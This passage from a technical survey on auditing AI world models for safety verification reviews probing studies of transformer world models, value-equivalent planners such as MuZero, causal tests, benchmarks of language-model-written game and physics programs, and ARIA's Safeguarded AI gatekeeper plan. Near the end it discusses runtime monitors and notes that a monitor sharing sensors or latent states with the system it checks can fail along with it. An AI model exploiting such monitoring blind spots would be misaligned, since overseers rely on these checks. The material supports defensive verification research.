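| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The first model found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips but usually failed when a few turns were changed. Training on aimless routes led to much better results on the new tests. This fits the recovery proofs, which require recorded actions to vary even when the state is the same.

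The researchers also drew the map implied by 6,400 rides from the random-walk model. It contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. As a control, they added random errors to valid rides at the model's error rate and drew the resulting map. The control map looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's errors were not just random. The researchers concluded that the model was very far from recovering the real street map.

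In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) dispute this after examining the random-walk model's internals. They found a representation of each intersection, and 99.4% of these encoded exactly the right set of legal moves. To test the streets, they inserted an intersection into the network's activations, supplied a move and checked which intersection became more active. It was the correct one for 76.6% of streets. They call the internal map highly faithful. That description is generous because the test failed for almost a quarter of the streets, although a different test identified the right next intersection 89.2% of the time.

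On their account, the model fails mostly by misidentifying its current position on the map. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping directions. When the signal for the current position weakens, the signal for a wrong intersection can dominate, and the model then treats an illegal move as legal. This happens mainly in unfamiliar conditions. The origins and destinations used to draw the map were typically 32 moves apart, while training rides started 9 moves from their goal. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference made most of the illegal moves much less likely.

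Their result for the compression test matters most to an auditor. They examined 146 pairs of histories. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the model's internal state showed the correct shared intersection after both histories. Moving the destination farther away while keeping the histories fixed lowered the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167. A low score may therefore mean only that the model loses track of its location later, not that it separates two histories at the point where they meet.

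If a forecast includes a non-existent street, it is wrong for a verifier that relies on it, whichever explanation is right. The explanation matters when repairing the model, because longer training rides might fix a model that loses track of its position but not one with a wrong map. Beckmann and colleagues could distinguish the two only because they had the network's activations and a correct map of Manhattan.

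Other researchers have changed the training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a transformer to predict its next latent state from the current one and the next token (*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*). They prove that if training fully succeeds, the latent state contains everything in the history that helps predict the future. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a model to predict several future moves at once improves compression on the taxi data. An additional change to the latent states made the model more robust to detours, but that test used a detour rate of only 1%.

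### Orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test how a model extrapolates from a few new examples. The tester proposes a state space and creates many small data sets whose labels depend only on the state. One set might label every wet-floor history 1 and every dry-floor history 0. The tester fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each set and compares the copies' predictions for new histories. Each copy should give two histories the same label if they lead to the same state, and the labels should often differ if they lead to different states. The method doesn't require a theory of how the network stores information.

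Their main experiment used a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The predictions were poor. A search for a formula to describe them gave a different answer for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not even contain the distance. As a control, a simple predictor given the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law all five times.

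The strange formulas don't show that the transformer had learned five different laws, because a formula search returns a formula even for predictions that follow no simple rule. The control is more persuasive, because it shows that the examples were sufficient for a predictor with the right state space.

The same paper looks for the state space that models use instead. In Othello, the transformer was less likely to separate two different boards if they had the same legal moves (0.458, against 0.625 for boards with different legal moves, where 1 is perfect). Beckmann and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the taxi model, whose representations cluster by legal moves. Grouping states this way is adequate for choosing a legal next move, but it could blur distinctions that a safety rule depends on. The Othello transformer still retained other information about the board. After further training,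 it could tell which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a network without the Othello pretraining.

Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ten force values from each of five solar systems and asked for the rest, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, but much stronger models have since replaced all three.

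Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the orbit failure to design choices. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated neighbouring bins as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn from data which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training, then varied how many past positions the model could see:

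| Past positions visible | Probe for force (R²) | Probe for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model computes something like Newton's force when given two positions, but when given a hundred it fits an ellipse to the whole orbit, as Kepler did, and its long forecasts are more accurate. An auditor who selected the model with the lowest error would therefore choose one that uses Kepler's variables. That may do no harm on undisturbed orbits, but if a rocket pushed the planet, the ellipse-fitting model would probably keep using positions from the old orbit, while the other model would need only two new positions. Liu and colleagues did not test such a push, and their simulations were simpler than the original ones.

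### Models that only have to predict returns

Some models aren't meant to describe the world fully. A planner uses a model mainly to compare how much reward different policies would earn, and Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define what such a model has to get right. Let v be a function that assigns a value to every state. For a policy π, the Bellman update adds the expected immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state:

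(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ·v(s′)]

Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if they give the same update for every π in Π and every v in V.

Suppose one model of the delivery robot predicts that mopping wets the floor, and another predicts that mopping leaves it dry. The models are equivalent unless some policy in Π mops and some function in V gives wet and dry floors different values. A function that counts deliveries, for example, might give both floors the same value.

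Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can shrink the set of equivalent models but never enlarge it. In a finite world with known rewards, only the true model remains once there are as many independent policies as actions and as many independent functions as states. For a robot with two actions and two floor states, that means two policies and two functions. An auditor of such a model should ask which policies and functions its training covered.

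*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) applies this analysis to MuZero, whose training aims at correct values rather than correct states. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues measured how close MuZero gets to correct values. They trained 80 agents on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the sum of discounted rewards that the model predicted with the sum that the real game would give.

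For the agent's own policy, the errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew over longer ones. The researchers then tried every possible sequence of four actions (eight in Cart Pole) from sampled states. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training were also inaccurate for the better policies that the same agents learned later.

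MuZero plays well anyway because its search favours actions to which its policy already gives high probability, and the model is most accurate for those. When He and colleagues removed that guidance and let the search explore freely, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. A safety verifier also has to search beyond the actions the policy favours, because it looks for the action sequences with the worst outcomes. These include sequences the agent has rarely or never tried, for which the model is least reliable.

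This does not prove that a value-only state space is the sole cause. MuZero's model was inaccurate over longer horizons even for its own policy, so it was not fully value equivalent. He and colleagues also did not run the same tests on models trained to reconstruct observations. But value-based training does not penalize a model's errors about policies missing from its data.

### Changed actions and altered objects

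A causal test has to change something and compare the result with what would have happened without the change. Kim recommends testing models on substituted actions and altered objects.

Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, do this with a simulator. They save its complete state and run it forward twice with the same random noise, once with an action a and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. The difference between the two latent futures is the effect of the action:

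Δz = z^a − z^ref

The world model also makes two forecasts from the same history, and the test compares their difference with Δz. For the mopping robot, the floor would be wetter in one of the simulator's runs than in the other, but the merged model's two forecasts would be identical. An auditor could apply this test to any model that takes actions as input, given access to its latent states and a suitable simulator.

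Do-JEPA also trains models on these differences. In one experiment, an action pushed one of four objects arranged in a ring, and each object passed the effect to the next. Three irrelevant variables were correlated with the action during training. One model was built to select a single variable as the action's direct target, following the common assumption that an action directly affects only a few variables. It selected an irrelevant variable in every test case. When it was also trained on which object responded first in the paired runs, it selected the pushed object in 99.95% of cases. Training on the order of the responses recovered the ring's four links exactly.

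Prediction error did not reveal these failures. The model with the lowest error did not represent where the action entered. Resani and Shi made the time steps coarser in a similar ring of six objects. With four stages of cause and effect inside one step, the score for recovering direct links fell from 0.999 to 0.337, while prediction error hardly changed. If two stages fall inside one step, a chain in which A affects B and B affects C produces the same data as A affecting both directly. The length of a model's time step therefore limits the causal structure that anyone can recover from it.

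The gains from images were smaller and more mixed. In a task where an agent pushes a block, training on the differences lowered the error in predicted effects, measured as distance between latent states, by 28.4% compared with a model trained on the same images without the comparison. On a separate set with ordinary actions, the latent error was 11.2% lower, but estimates of how far the block moved were 3% worse when it did move.

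In a second task, which changed the block's mass and friction, the error in predicted effects was about 20% lower, but ordinary forecasts became 51–53% less accurate. Fine-tuning an existing model avoided nearly all of that loss of accuracy and still lowered the error in predicted effects by about 13%. All of this requires a simulator that can restore a state exactly, which is not possible in a real factory.

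*Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (Liu and Chen, 2026) edits models' latent states to test whether the models use information about contact and hidden objects when it matters. The data were 900 simulated sequences in which two objects moved freely, collided or passed out of sight. Three types of model, none of which takes actions as input, received eight frames and predicted the next eight.

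For each type of event, Liu and Chen found a direction in the latent state associated with it, removed that direction and measured how much the forecast worsened during the event. Removing the contact direction raised the error during collisions by 0.0032 on average, while removing a matched random direction raised it by about 0.0014. Removing the hidden-object direction caused a larger increase, 0.0071, but removing a random one raised the error by about 0.0085. The comparison with random directions therefore supports a specific role for contact information but not for object permanence.

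### What finite testing cannot exclude

Like a probe, every test in this section starts from a state space that someone has proposed. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their 2025 paper. Paired runs depend on the simulator in the same way, so a simulator without a floor variable will show no effect of mopping.

Tests can also be too short to reveal a difference. In the disc game, no test of 990 moves or fewer can separate the two boards. Automata theory guarantees that if two automata with m and n states differ, they differ on some sequence shorter than m + n. If the auditor knew that a model had no more states than the Manhattan map, this limit would be about 42 million moves, and there are far too many sequences up to that length to try. A neural network with a continuous latent state usually has no useful bound on n.

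Random sampling avoids testing every state, but it can miss rare failures. If 1,000 randomly chosen taxi states all pass, an auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of states would fail. That still allows about 63,000 failing states out of 21 million. The guarantee also covers only states drawn in the same way as the sample, so it does not apply to an agent or attacker that steers towards the failures.

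## Benchmarks of world models written by language models

An auditor can list the variables of a code world model without training a probe, but must still judge whether they are the right variables and whether the rules connect them correctly. Researchers have begun to measure both, mostly by comparing AI-written programs with reference versions or with recordings of the modeled system.

### How a language model writes, tests and repairs a program

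*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that work with text, describes two ways of using a language model. The language model can predict each next state itself, or it can write a program that does so and then runs without it.

The program's form depends on the task. For a game, *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (Serapio, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) requires functions that return the next state after an action, the legal actions, whose turn it is, the rewards and what each player observes. Games with hidden information need one more function, which takes a player's observations and returns a full history that could have produced them.

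A planning domain, usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), describes the world through yes-or-no facts called predicates. Each action has parameters, preconditions that must hold beforehand, and effects. For the delivery robot, the action "mop" might have a room as its parameter, water in the tank as its precondition and a wet floor as its effect. A partially observable stochastic game is more general and specifies the players, the states, each player's actions, the probability of each next state and what each player observes.

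In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a game's rules in words and records of five plays of it. The language model wrote a Python program, and software turned every recorded move into tests of whether the program predicted the right next state, observation, reward and legal actions. Error messages from failed tests went back to the language model, which rewrote the program. Repairs either continued in one conversation or branched into a tree of versions, with a sampling rule that favoured versions that passed many tests or had received few repairs. The process stopped when every test passed or the budget ran out.

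Serapio and colleagues check programs for which no recorded games exist, in four stages:

1. The code compiles, and every required function exists and returns the right type of data.
2. In 100 random playthroughs, the program does not crash, repeated actions give repeated results (apart from chance events), and legal moves exist until the game ends and not afterwards.
3. The program agrees with about five short scenarios that a leading language model wrote from the rules.
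4. In games with hidden information, the histories that the program produces fit what the player saw.

The merged robot model would pass the first two stages and fail the third only if a scenario involved a wet floor. The language model writes the scenarios from the same description as the program, so if the description omits wet floors, the tests probably will too. Li and colleagues note that each checking method works in only one domain, so the field has no general standard for a correct program.

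### Hidden cards

Lehrach and colleagues obtained correct programs for all five of their games without hidden information. For games with hidden information, they compared an "open deck" condition, in which the recorded games included the hidden cards, with a "closed deck" condition, in which the recorded games included only what one player could see. The table gives accuracy on new games.

| Game | Open deck: next state correct | Open deck: inferred history fits | Closed deck: inferred history fits |
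|---|---|---|---|
| Quadranto | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% | 97% |
| Bargaining | 98% | 100% | 67% |
| Hand of war | 98% | 94% | 82% |
| Gin rummy | 75% | 54% | 10% |

The gin rummy program still failed after 500 calls to the language model. Lehrach and colleagues attribute this to the game's scoring, which has several steps that depend on one another. The closed-deck program for bargaining passed every test drawn from its five training games but failed a third of the new tests, which is a clearer warning for an auditor.

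With a closed deck, the software can test whether the program's inferred history reproduces what the player saw, but it can't test the hidden state directly. As the thirteen-card deck showed, very different state spaces can pass this test. Lehrach and colleagues rely on the written rules and the required list of functions to discourage trivial answers. They also suggest that their agent may have played Hand of war better in the closed-deck condition because the program was free to use a simpler state space. However, a safety specification might need details that the simpler state space leaves out.

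The tests for inferred histories also check only whether a history is possible, not how probable it is, so a function that treats wet floors as common and one that treats them as rare could both pass.

### Nine games with a reference answer

Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, provide the most direct evidence on whether AI-written state spaces are right. Their benchmark has 44 scenarios: 10 toy environments for testing the scoring method, 9 simple games, 11 open-ended situations and 14 situations in which local culture may matter. Five language models wrote stochastic games for the last three groups, which gave 410 first attempts. The researchers applied three kinds of check:

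- **Mechanical:** the program runs, its probabilities add up to 1, and its states, actions and endings are consistent.
- **Structural:** its states, actions and transitions match those of a reference.
- **Semantic:** it contains the elements on a checklist and avoids unsupported ones. Software applied the checklist.

On the games, 134 of 135 programs passed the mechanical check and all 135 passed the semantic one. Only 28 matched the reference exactly.

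To measure structural agreement, the software pairs up the players, states and actions of the two models, so that different names do no harm. It then compares everything that can happen within three moves of the start. Coverage is the share of the reference that the program reproduces, precision is the share of the program that the reference supports, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision)

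Suppose the reference model of the delivery robot has 8 transitions and a language model's version has 20, of which 6 match. Coverage is 6/8 = 0.75 and precision is 6/20 = 0.30, so F1 is 0.45/1.05, or about 0.43. The real score also accounts for probabilities and endings. The mean F1 for the games was 0.366 and the median was 0.178. Without the exact matches, the mean would be about 0.20, so programs that didn't match the reference exactly were usually far from it.

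| Language model | Coverage | Precision | Mean F1 | Exact matches (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1 |

Coverage exceeds precision in every row, which Djaffal and colleagues take as a sign that the language models mostly added structure. In their clearest example, game G6, the reference has two bid levels and the case explicitly rules out inventing others. Claude Opus 5 wrote a valid program with bids of 0, 1, 2 and 3, which grew to 101 states and scored 0.038. The extra bids change which strategies the players can use to coordinate, so a planner using this program would solve a different game.

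The harm an invented action does depends on the specification. If something must never happen, extra possibilities can at worst cause false alarms, as in a sound abstraction. But if a person must always have a way out, an invented exit can produce a false proof. Djaffal and colleagues have the second kind of rule in mind, since they want to use such models to calculate how much power people keep over outcomes.

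The scores do not measure the language models' general ability. Llama 3.3, the oldest of the five, had the most exact matches, and Claude Opus 5 had the fewest, although all its programs were valid. This may be partly because the score penalises legitimate differences in granularity. If a program reproduced all 8 of the robot's transitions but split each into two equivalent copies, for damp and soaked floors, its coverage would be 1, its precision 0.5 and its F1 about 0.67. Under bisimulation, the two models would count as equivalent. The researchers also attribute to granularity the low scores, 0.68 to 0.78, of three of the ten toy models, which they wrote by hand as easy cases.

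Agreement also varied more between games than between language models. Mean F1 was 0.095 on game G2 and 0.634 on G4. Djaffal and colleagues think that when all five language models differ from a reference, the game probably allows several reasonable models. Even the same language model did not consistently produce the same model of a game. The researchers sent each prompt three times with the randomness setting at zero, and only 4 of the 45 pairs of language model and game matched the reference every time. The results of auditing one program therefore may not apply to the next program produced from the same prompt.

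Djaffal and colleagues switched off the language models' reasoning for these tests, so the results may understate what the models can do. The limit of three moves may also overstate it, since two programs could match for three moves and differ on the fourth. The researchers did not test whether a low score changes the conclusion of a safety calculation, which an auditor would most want to know.

### Missing people and missing choices

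In the open-ended situations, which involve matters such as scarce resources and conflicting authority, four of the five language models made the opposite error. They left out most of the features in the references (coverage of 0.21 to 0.38), although the references supported most of what they wrote (precision of 0.77 to 0.86). Claude Opus 5 was again the exception, with coverage of 0.72 and precision of 0.45. These scores are not comparable with those for the games because the references here are lists of features instead of complete models.

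On average, the programs had about half as many players as the references required. Someone not modeled as a player might still appear in a state description, but a calculation of each player's options would skip them.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how little the mechanical check establishes. All 27 of its programs in the main comparison passed, but when Djaffal and colleagues examined one valid program for each of the 11 situations, only one gave any player a choice between actions, and only one included chance. For Claude Opus 5, all 11 gave a player a choice and 10 included chance. A program with neither choices nor chance has only one possible course of events, so a proof about it is easy and nearly worthless.

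The semantic checklist did not reveal these differences. Djaffal and colleagues chose its items in advance and have not yet run their planned human annotation, so its agreement with human judgement is unknown. A separate test would be needed to find out whether people reading the programs would catch the omissions.

### Adding a country's name

For the 14 cultural scenarios, Djaffal and colleagues compared a description that named the country with one that did not. The semantic scores changed by at most 0.019. Structural F1 fell by 0.144 for Qwen, 0.061 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.021 for Claude Opus 5, and rose by 0.010 for Llama. They also report a small fall for DeepSeek, but the paper is inconsistent about whether DeepSeek ever ran without the country's name.

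In one scenario, a human-resources robot receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, with no evidence. With the label "Crowded India", Llama wrote a model with 8 states in which the robot can go from analysing the evidence to taking action in two steps. With the label "USA (Native American)", it wrote a chain of 16 states. The label changed how many steps separated an unverified claim from a punishment. No program contained a stereotype, so a search for offensive words would have missed this difference. However, both labels add more than a country's name, and only one author judged how serious the changes were.

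Chance could explain much of the average effect. Each language model wrote only one program per scenario and condition, using settings that allowed some randomness. On the games, Qwen's F1 had a standard deviation of about 0.36 between runs of the same prompt. If the cultural scenarios were equally noisy, the difference between two averages of 14 programs would have a standard error of about 0.14, roughly the size of Qwen's drop. This is only a rough guide because the two scores are calculated differently. Attributing the change to the label would require repeated runs under each condition.

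A change of country can also justify a change in the model, because laws and procedures differ between countries. Under the plan, annotators would see pairs of models without the labels and judge whether the scenario supports each difference.

### The right facts with the wrong conditions

A program can contain every necessary variable and still connect them wrongly. *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports separate scores for the parts of a planning domain, which helps to distinguish missing variables from wrong connections. In its system, one language-model agent searches the web for details missing from the description, another writes the program, and two more test it, one with unit tests and the other by trying out tasks in the simulated world. The search can add variables that weren't in the description, so an auditor would want a record of where each one came from.

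With GPT-4.1-mini, 93.1% of the domains for a benchmark of 103 planning problems were executable. The F1 scores against the reference domains were:

| Part of the domain | F1 |
|---|---|
| Predicates (the facts that the model tracks) | 87.2% |
| Parameters of actions | 82.3% |
| Effects of actions | 68.2% |
| Preconditions of actions | 63.7% |

Domains that fail to run apparently score zero, so dividing by the 93.1% that run gives scores of about 94% for predicates and 68% for preconditions among working domains. GPT-4.1-mini identified most of the facts but made far more mistakes about when an action is possible and what it changes. It is a weak model by current standards, so the gap between the scores matters more than the scores themselves. An auditor who checks the variable list is therefore checking the part most likely to be right.

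A benchmark of 32 text games gave a similar result. According to automated grading, every program contained the critical objects and 97% contained the critical actions, but players could win only 15% of the games. Repair did not remove this imbalance. When Hu and colleagues examined errors by hand, the early ones were mostly errors of form, such as functions with the wrong number of inputs. Repair eliminated those, and the remaining errors were increasingly about how the world changes.

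### A fingertip that ignored its arm

Bai and Xiong (2026), in *VisualPatchWorld*, found a clear case of wrong causal structure in a simulated robot arm with two links. The recorded state includes the angles of both joints, θ₁ and θ₂, and the position of the fingertip. If the links have lengths l₁ and l₂ and the base is at the origin, the fingertip is at

x = l₁·cos θ₁ + l₂·cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = l₁·sin θ₁ + l₂·sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

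The motors therefore move the fingertip only by changing the angles. Bai and Xiong tried six earlier methods of writing code world models, each with three language models. Of the 18 programs, 17 loaded, and none of them used a trigonometric function. They moved the fingertip directly in response to the action, as if the fingertip were a free point.

Such a program lacks the causal link from the joint angles to the fingertip. If an engineer locked both joints in the program, the fingertip would still move. A search of the variable list would not reveal this error, because every variable is present.

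Better constants cannot fix this. Each link is 12 cm long, so the straight arm reaches 24 cm. Turning the first joint by 0.1 radians moves the fingertip about 2.4 cm up when the arm points right, but about 2.4 cm left when it points up. A program with one fixed response per action must get at least one of these wrong, and the average movement across all directions is zero. That probably explains why the best free-point program in one of Bai and Xiong's own runs ended up barely responding to actions, with a frozen fingertip.

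The labels may have contributed to the mistake, since the data listed the two joint angles as "arm.x" and "arm.y", which look like coordinates. However, the prompt Bai and Xiong used for their own method warned that such names were generic.

Their method, VisualPatchWorld, separates the form of a law from its constants:

1. A language model proposes six programs that differ in structure, such as which variables affect which others. Each has at most 12 named constants.
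2. A numerical optimiser fits the constants of all six to the recordings.
3. The software keeps the program with the lowest error over five steps of data it has not used for fitting.

The method can also add a "mechanism bank", a list of 24 general laws of mechanics that the same language model writes before it sees any task. A final stage revises the program four times, using shapes and limits that software detects in the recordings. The table shows how often a planner using each program completed the arm's task. With a program that predicted no change, the planner completed it 16.4% of the time.

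| Language model | Best earlier method | Six candidates | With mechanism bank | With revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 49.6% | 83.6% | 86.0% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.4% | 49.2% | 86.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 36.4% | 16.4% | 84.4% | 100% |

Qwen3.5 proposed the correct geometry in every run, and the fitted link lengths were within 3% of the true values. Qwen3-Coder never proposed it without the mechanism bank, so the selection step had no correct candidate to choose. An auditor could ask for the rejected candidates, which show what other causal structures were considered.

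The comparison with earlier methods is somewhat uneven because Bai and Xiong rebuilt those methods for their own tasks, left out some components and gave them fewer recordings. They allowed Lehrach and colleagues' method 50 repair attempts instead of 500. They supplied the state variables to every method, so the experiment tests whether language models can connect variables but not whether they can choose them.

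Across four tasks, 16 of the 72 programs from earlier methods produced output that almost never depended on the action. Comparing a program's forecasts for two actions, as Resani and Shi do, would expose this fault.

Names in the code and descriptions of it could also mislead an auditor. gpt-oss-120b described one candidate as a "two-link arm", but the code treated the joint angles as the coordinates of a base. In another task, where an agent must pass through a door in a wall, two candidates were described as modelling obstacles, but they blocked movement near the door, the only place where the agent could cross.

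### Walls and limits that the recordings rarely show

In the task with the door, only 21 of 892 recorded transitions touched the wall. Bai and Xiong tested 48 candidate programs by pushing the agent into the wall. In 43 of them, the agent passed through the wall every time, and the other five did not model the wall either. Planners using the selected programs still succeeded about 94% of the time. A verifier could not use such a program to prove that the agent never hits the wall.

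The robot arm had a similar gap. Two runs selected the same geometry with nearly identical constants, but only one program stopped the elbow at about 2.77 radians, close to the simulator's limit of 2.79. Removing the line of code that did this lowered the success rate to 82.8%, and adding it to the other program raised success to the ceiling. The prediction error on new recordings barely changed, because the recordings rarely reached the limit. The revision stage found the limit by looking for moments when an action should have pushed the elbow past the edge of its recorded range but did not. This works only if the recordings contain such moments, though a few are enough (25 in this case).

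Average error can hide a model's mistakes in rare situations, even when the data contains those situations. In a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, 87% of the contacts used for checking were on the T's bottom bar, but contacts on the rarely touched sides rotate the block. In a diagnostic experiment, revision guided by the average error led to 45.9% success, and giving each face equal weight raised that to 80.0%.

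The better programs in that experiment still had the wrong law for the pusher, and the fitting process compensated by distorting other constants. Across runs, friction ranged from 0.9 to −0.13 and the block's mass shrank to 0.0003. One advantage of readable code is that an auditor can see a negative friction value, recognize it as physically impossible, and suspect a missing mechanism without knowing which one.

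Another remedy is to supply the missing variables from outside the recordings. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs for Atari games from lists of objects and recorded moves. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, the lists came from the console's memory and omitted platform edges and the places where ladders begin. The researchers added a "skill file" with the layout, the meaning of the actions and other background. With it, Qwen3-Coder's program predicted the player's exact next position in 46.2% of new cases, up from 24.4%. Accuracy rose from 13.7% to 35.2% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, but only from 29.8% to 31.3% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The file contains more than the layout, so the gains can't be attributed to the missing variables alone.

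A score that pools all actions can also hide which causal links are wrong. When Dong and colleagues held each action for eight frames, the *Montezuma's Revenge* program placed the player correctly 99% of the time when the player did nothing, about half the time for left and right, and at most 1% of the time for up, down and fire. An exact pixel match is a strict test, but a verifier that relied on this program would have almost no accurate forecasts for three of the six actions.

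Dong and colleagues scored only the player's position, so a program could omit an enemy and lose no points on moves that the enemy did not affect. Their programs are also deterministic, but enemies in some of the games move or reappear at random, so an action that looks safe in the program can still kill the player in the game.

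## Modelling languages and model designs meant to be read

A language model can write almost any rule in almost any form in Python, which makes a missing or misplaced rule hard to notice. Several groups are working on narrower languages and designs in which every variable and causal link has a known place. Most of this work is plans, prototypes and illustrations, so it shows what a format makes visible but doesn't show how well people can use it to audit a model.

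### ARIA's plan for auditable models

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the original plan for ARIA's programme of the same name, which has a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's page. A "gatekeeper" AI would keep an autonomous system, such as one that balances a power grid, within agreed limits by proving facts about that system's effects. Human experts and AI "copilots" would write the world model together. Every proof would depend on that model, so Dalrymple wanted teams of people to audit it. The modelling language therefore had to be understandable to people and suitable for formal proof.

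Models from different fields also had to connect. A lockdown in an epidemic model, for instance, would change electricity demand in a grid model. Someone who audited only the grid model would miss that cause.

Dalrymple planned to build a "meta-ontology", a framework in which people can write many different lists of the kinds of things in the world, since no fixed list would ever be complete. Differential equations are an example, as they can describe how quantities change without specifying which quantities. Such a framework has a place for every variable, but someone still has to think of each one. It also leaves the granularity open, because Dalrymple wanted to allow continuous or even infinite-dimensional state spaces.

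The plan included an £18 million machine-learning strand to help experts build models and to train controllers that provably meet specifications. ARIA cancelled it after a first phase in which teams developed full proposals. In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that AI had progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved the money into tools. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, and the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Vilkinsons (2026), the head of the software company HASH, writes in a post also titled *Safeguarded AI* that the programme no longer considers fine-tuning models for verification necessary. If general-purpose models write the world models, the readability of those world models has to come mostly from the language and the tools.

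The revised thesis keeps the idea of a common framework. Ammann wants one "substrate" in which people can express and combine differential equations, Markov processes and other modelling languages, and compares this to the theory behind SQL databases. The substrate should handle both known probabilities and uncertainty to which nobody can assign a probability. For the delivery robot, it could record both that 5% of days are wet and that the overshoot risk lies in the range [0.001, 0.2]. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, including one led by Fernando Rosas, whose work on transducers appeared earlier. Together, the projects are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages.

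### Storage for AI agents, views for people

In the 2024 plan, people would read the modelling language itself. The 2026 thesis proposes storing programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects, like the trees a compiler builds from source code. Many AI agents would edit their own copies in parallel. Ammann argues that text is unsuitable for searching and changing very large world models.

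This format could help an auditor find everything that affects a variable such as floor_wet. In a text file, a person has to search for the variable's name and any other name that refers to the same thing, while in a structured model, a query could return every rule that changes the variable. If the query returns rules for rain and drying but none for the mop, an auditor who knows about the mop can see that the model is missing that link. Ammann also wants the store to preserve abandoned branches, which would show auditors what other state spaces the AI agents tried.

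But people would see only a view of the stored object. Ammann answers that automatic proof checking reduces what people have to trust, leaving mainly the specifications and the assumptions around them. An "interaction layer" would present the decisions that people need to make and keep the rest readable. Its auditing tools would look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Other tools would translate between text and diagrams or show where a choice came from.

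This is a reasonable answer to half of the problem. Drawing a stored object as text or a diagram is mechanical, so people could test or even verify the software that does it. Choosing which of ten thousand assumptions to show an auditor takes judgement. If a language model makes that choice, it may share the blind spots of the language model that wrote the world model. The tests that Serapio and colleagues' system derived from a game's description have a similar weakness. Ammann describes the auditing tools as capabilities that the programme would like to see, so there are no results yet that address this worry.

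Ammann also wants monitors that compare a running system's observations with its world model. This could work well for the merged robot model, which puts the probability of two or more overshoots in a day of ten runs at about 0.5%. On a wet day, the true probability is 62%. A few wet days would cast strong doubt on the model, though the robot would already have overshot several times. Wang and colleagues warn that a monitor that shares sensors or latent states with the system it checks can fail along with it. A monitor that reads only the world model's latent state cannot detect a wet floor that the encoder has merged with a dry one.

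HASH leads the programme's research on interaction between people and AI. Vilkinsons mentions a tool called Brunch as an example of the company's work on writing, eliciting and auditing formal models, but does not describe how it works or what auditors have achieved with it. HASH is also running pilot projects with firms in chemical and biopharmaceutical supply chains.

### Boxes and arrows in CatColab

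CatColab, a collaborative modelling tool from the Topos Institute, is the part of the programme that readers can most easily try. Patterson (2024) announced it as a way to make modelling languages based on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, accessible to people without training in it. The user chooses a type of diagram, which determines the kinds of element the model can contain.

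Causal loop diagrams are the simplest type. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) gives an example with two variables and two signed links:

Prey → Predator (+)

Predator → Prey (−)

More prey lead to more predators, and more predators lead to fewer prey. The reader multiplies the signs of the links to find the sign of a chain. Here the first link is plus and the second is minus, so the loop is minus and counteracts any change in either population. The same notation could link mopping to wetness and wetness to overshoots, with a plus on each link.

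Such a diagram shows the variables and the assumed causes at a glance, but nothing about which situations count as the same. As *ModelCollab*, a description of an earlier tool, points out, it doesn't even separate amounts, such as money in a bank, from rates, such as yearly income. Other types of diagram require more detail:

| Type | What the author must supply | What stays merged or unstated |
|---|---|---|
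| Causal loop diagram | Variables and signed links | Values, rates and the strength of each effect |
| System structure diagram | Which variables are stocks (amounts) or flows (rates), and which stocks each flow connects | The equations |
| Stock-and-flow diagram with equations | The rate of every flow | Differences between things in the same stock |
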